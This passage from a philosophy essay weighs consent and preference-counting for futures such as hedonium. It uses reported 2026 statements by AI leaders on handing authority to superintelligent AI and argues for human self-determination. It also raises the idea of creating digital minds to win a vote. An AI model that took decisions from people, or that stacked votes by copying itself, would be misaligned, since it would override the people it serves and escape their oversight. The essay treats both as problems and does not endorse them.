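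Better sampling would improve the evidence, but answering a survey isn't the same as giving consent, and it doesn't authorize anyone to settle galaxies. Even if 99% of a perfect sample wanted to plug in, we would have to ask the other 1% before doing anything to them.

People's answers may also change as virtual worlds become more familiar. Suppose most people accept the machine by 2060. If they have lived both kinds of life and can compare them, their answers may be better evidence than ours. If they have simply grown used to simulations, status quo bias may now favor the machine. And if companies have spent decades shaping what people want, the change looks more like a slow version of Arneson's pill. Even if their answers are poor evidence, their claim to live as they choose is harder to dismiss, since nobody's desires are free of outside influence.

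Digital minds would make counting people's wishes even harder. Forethought expects them to outnumber humans quickly because they can copy themselves. If all 8 billion humans opposed hedonium, someone could create 10 billion digital minds that favored it and win with 56% of the vote. A fair procedure would need a rule about minds created to win the vote that doesn't silence digital minds with interests of their own.

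The preferences of other civilizations might matter too. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", and that insisting on our own norms at all costs could be objectionable and unwise. This is a reason to be cautious about claiming every galaxy within reach, but it gives us no guidance on hedonium, since we don't know what any such beings want.

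### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios news article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Supporters of this view give the example of self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers.

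Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said people should keep control over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight, and that chief executive Dario Amodei has often argued for human control.

Amodei then rejected the report's account of his views, though Axios stood by its reporting. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as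 driving a car or designing a drug.

The dispute was about who should choose, and the reports don't mention hedonium. The argument from self-driving cars works because nearly everyone agrees on what a safer car is, and we can count the accidents. People who disagree about hedonism share no measure by which an AI could prove that it chooses futures better than they do. Amodei's appeal to self-determination doesn't depend on such a measure, because it supports people's right to choose even if an AI would choose more efficiently. Someone who refuses the experience machine for a bad reason has a similar claim to decide for themselves.

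In distant galaxies, governing is hard to distinguish from completing a task. An AI assigned to "produce as much happiness as possible from this galaxy" might do so without giving orders to anyone. But whoever assigned the task would already have decided that the galaxy should be used for happiness, and the AI would decide what counts as happiness unless people had settled that first.
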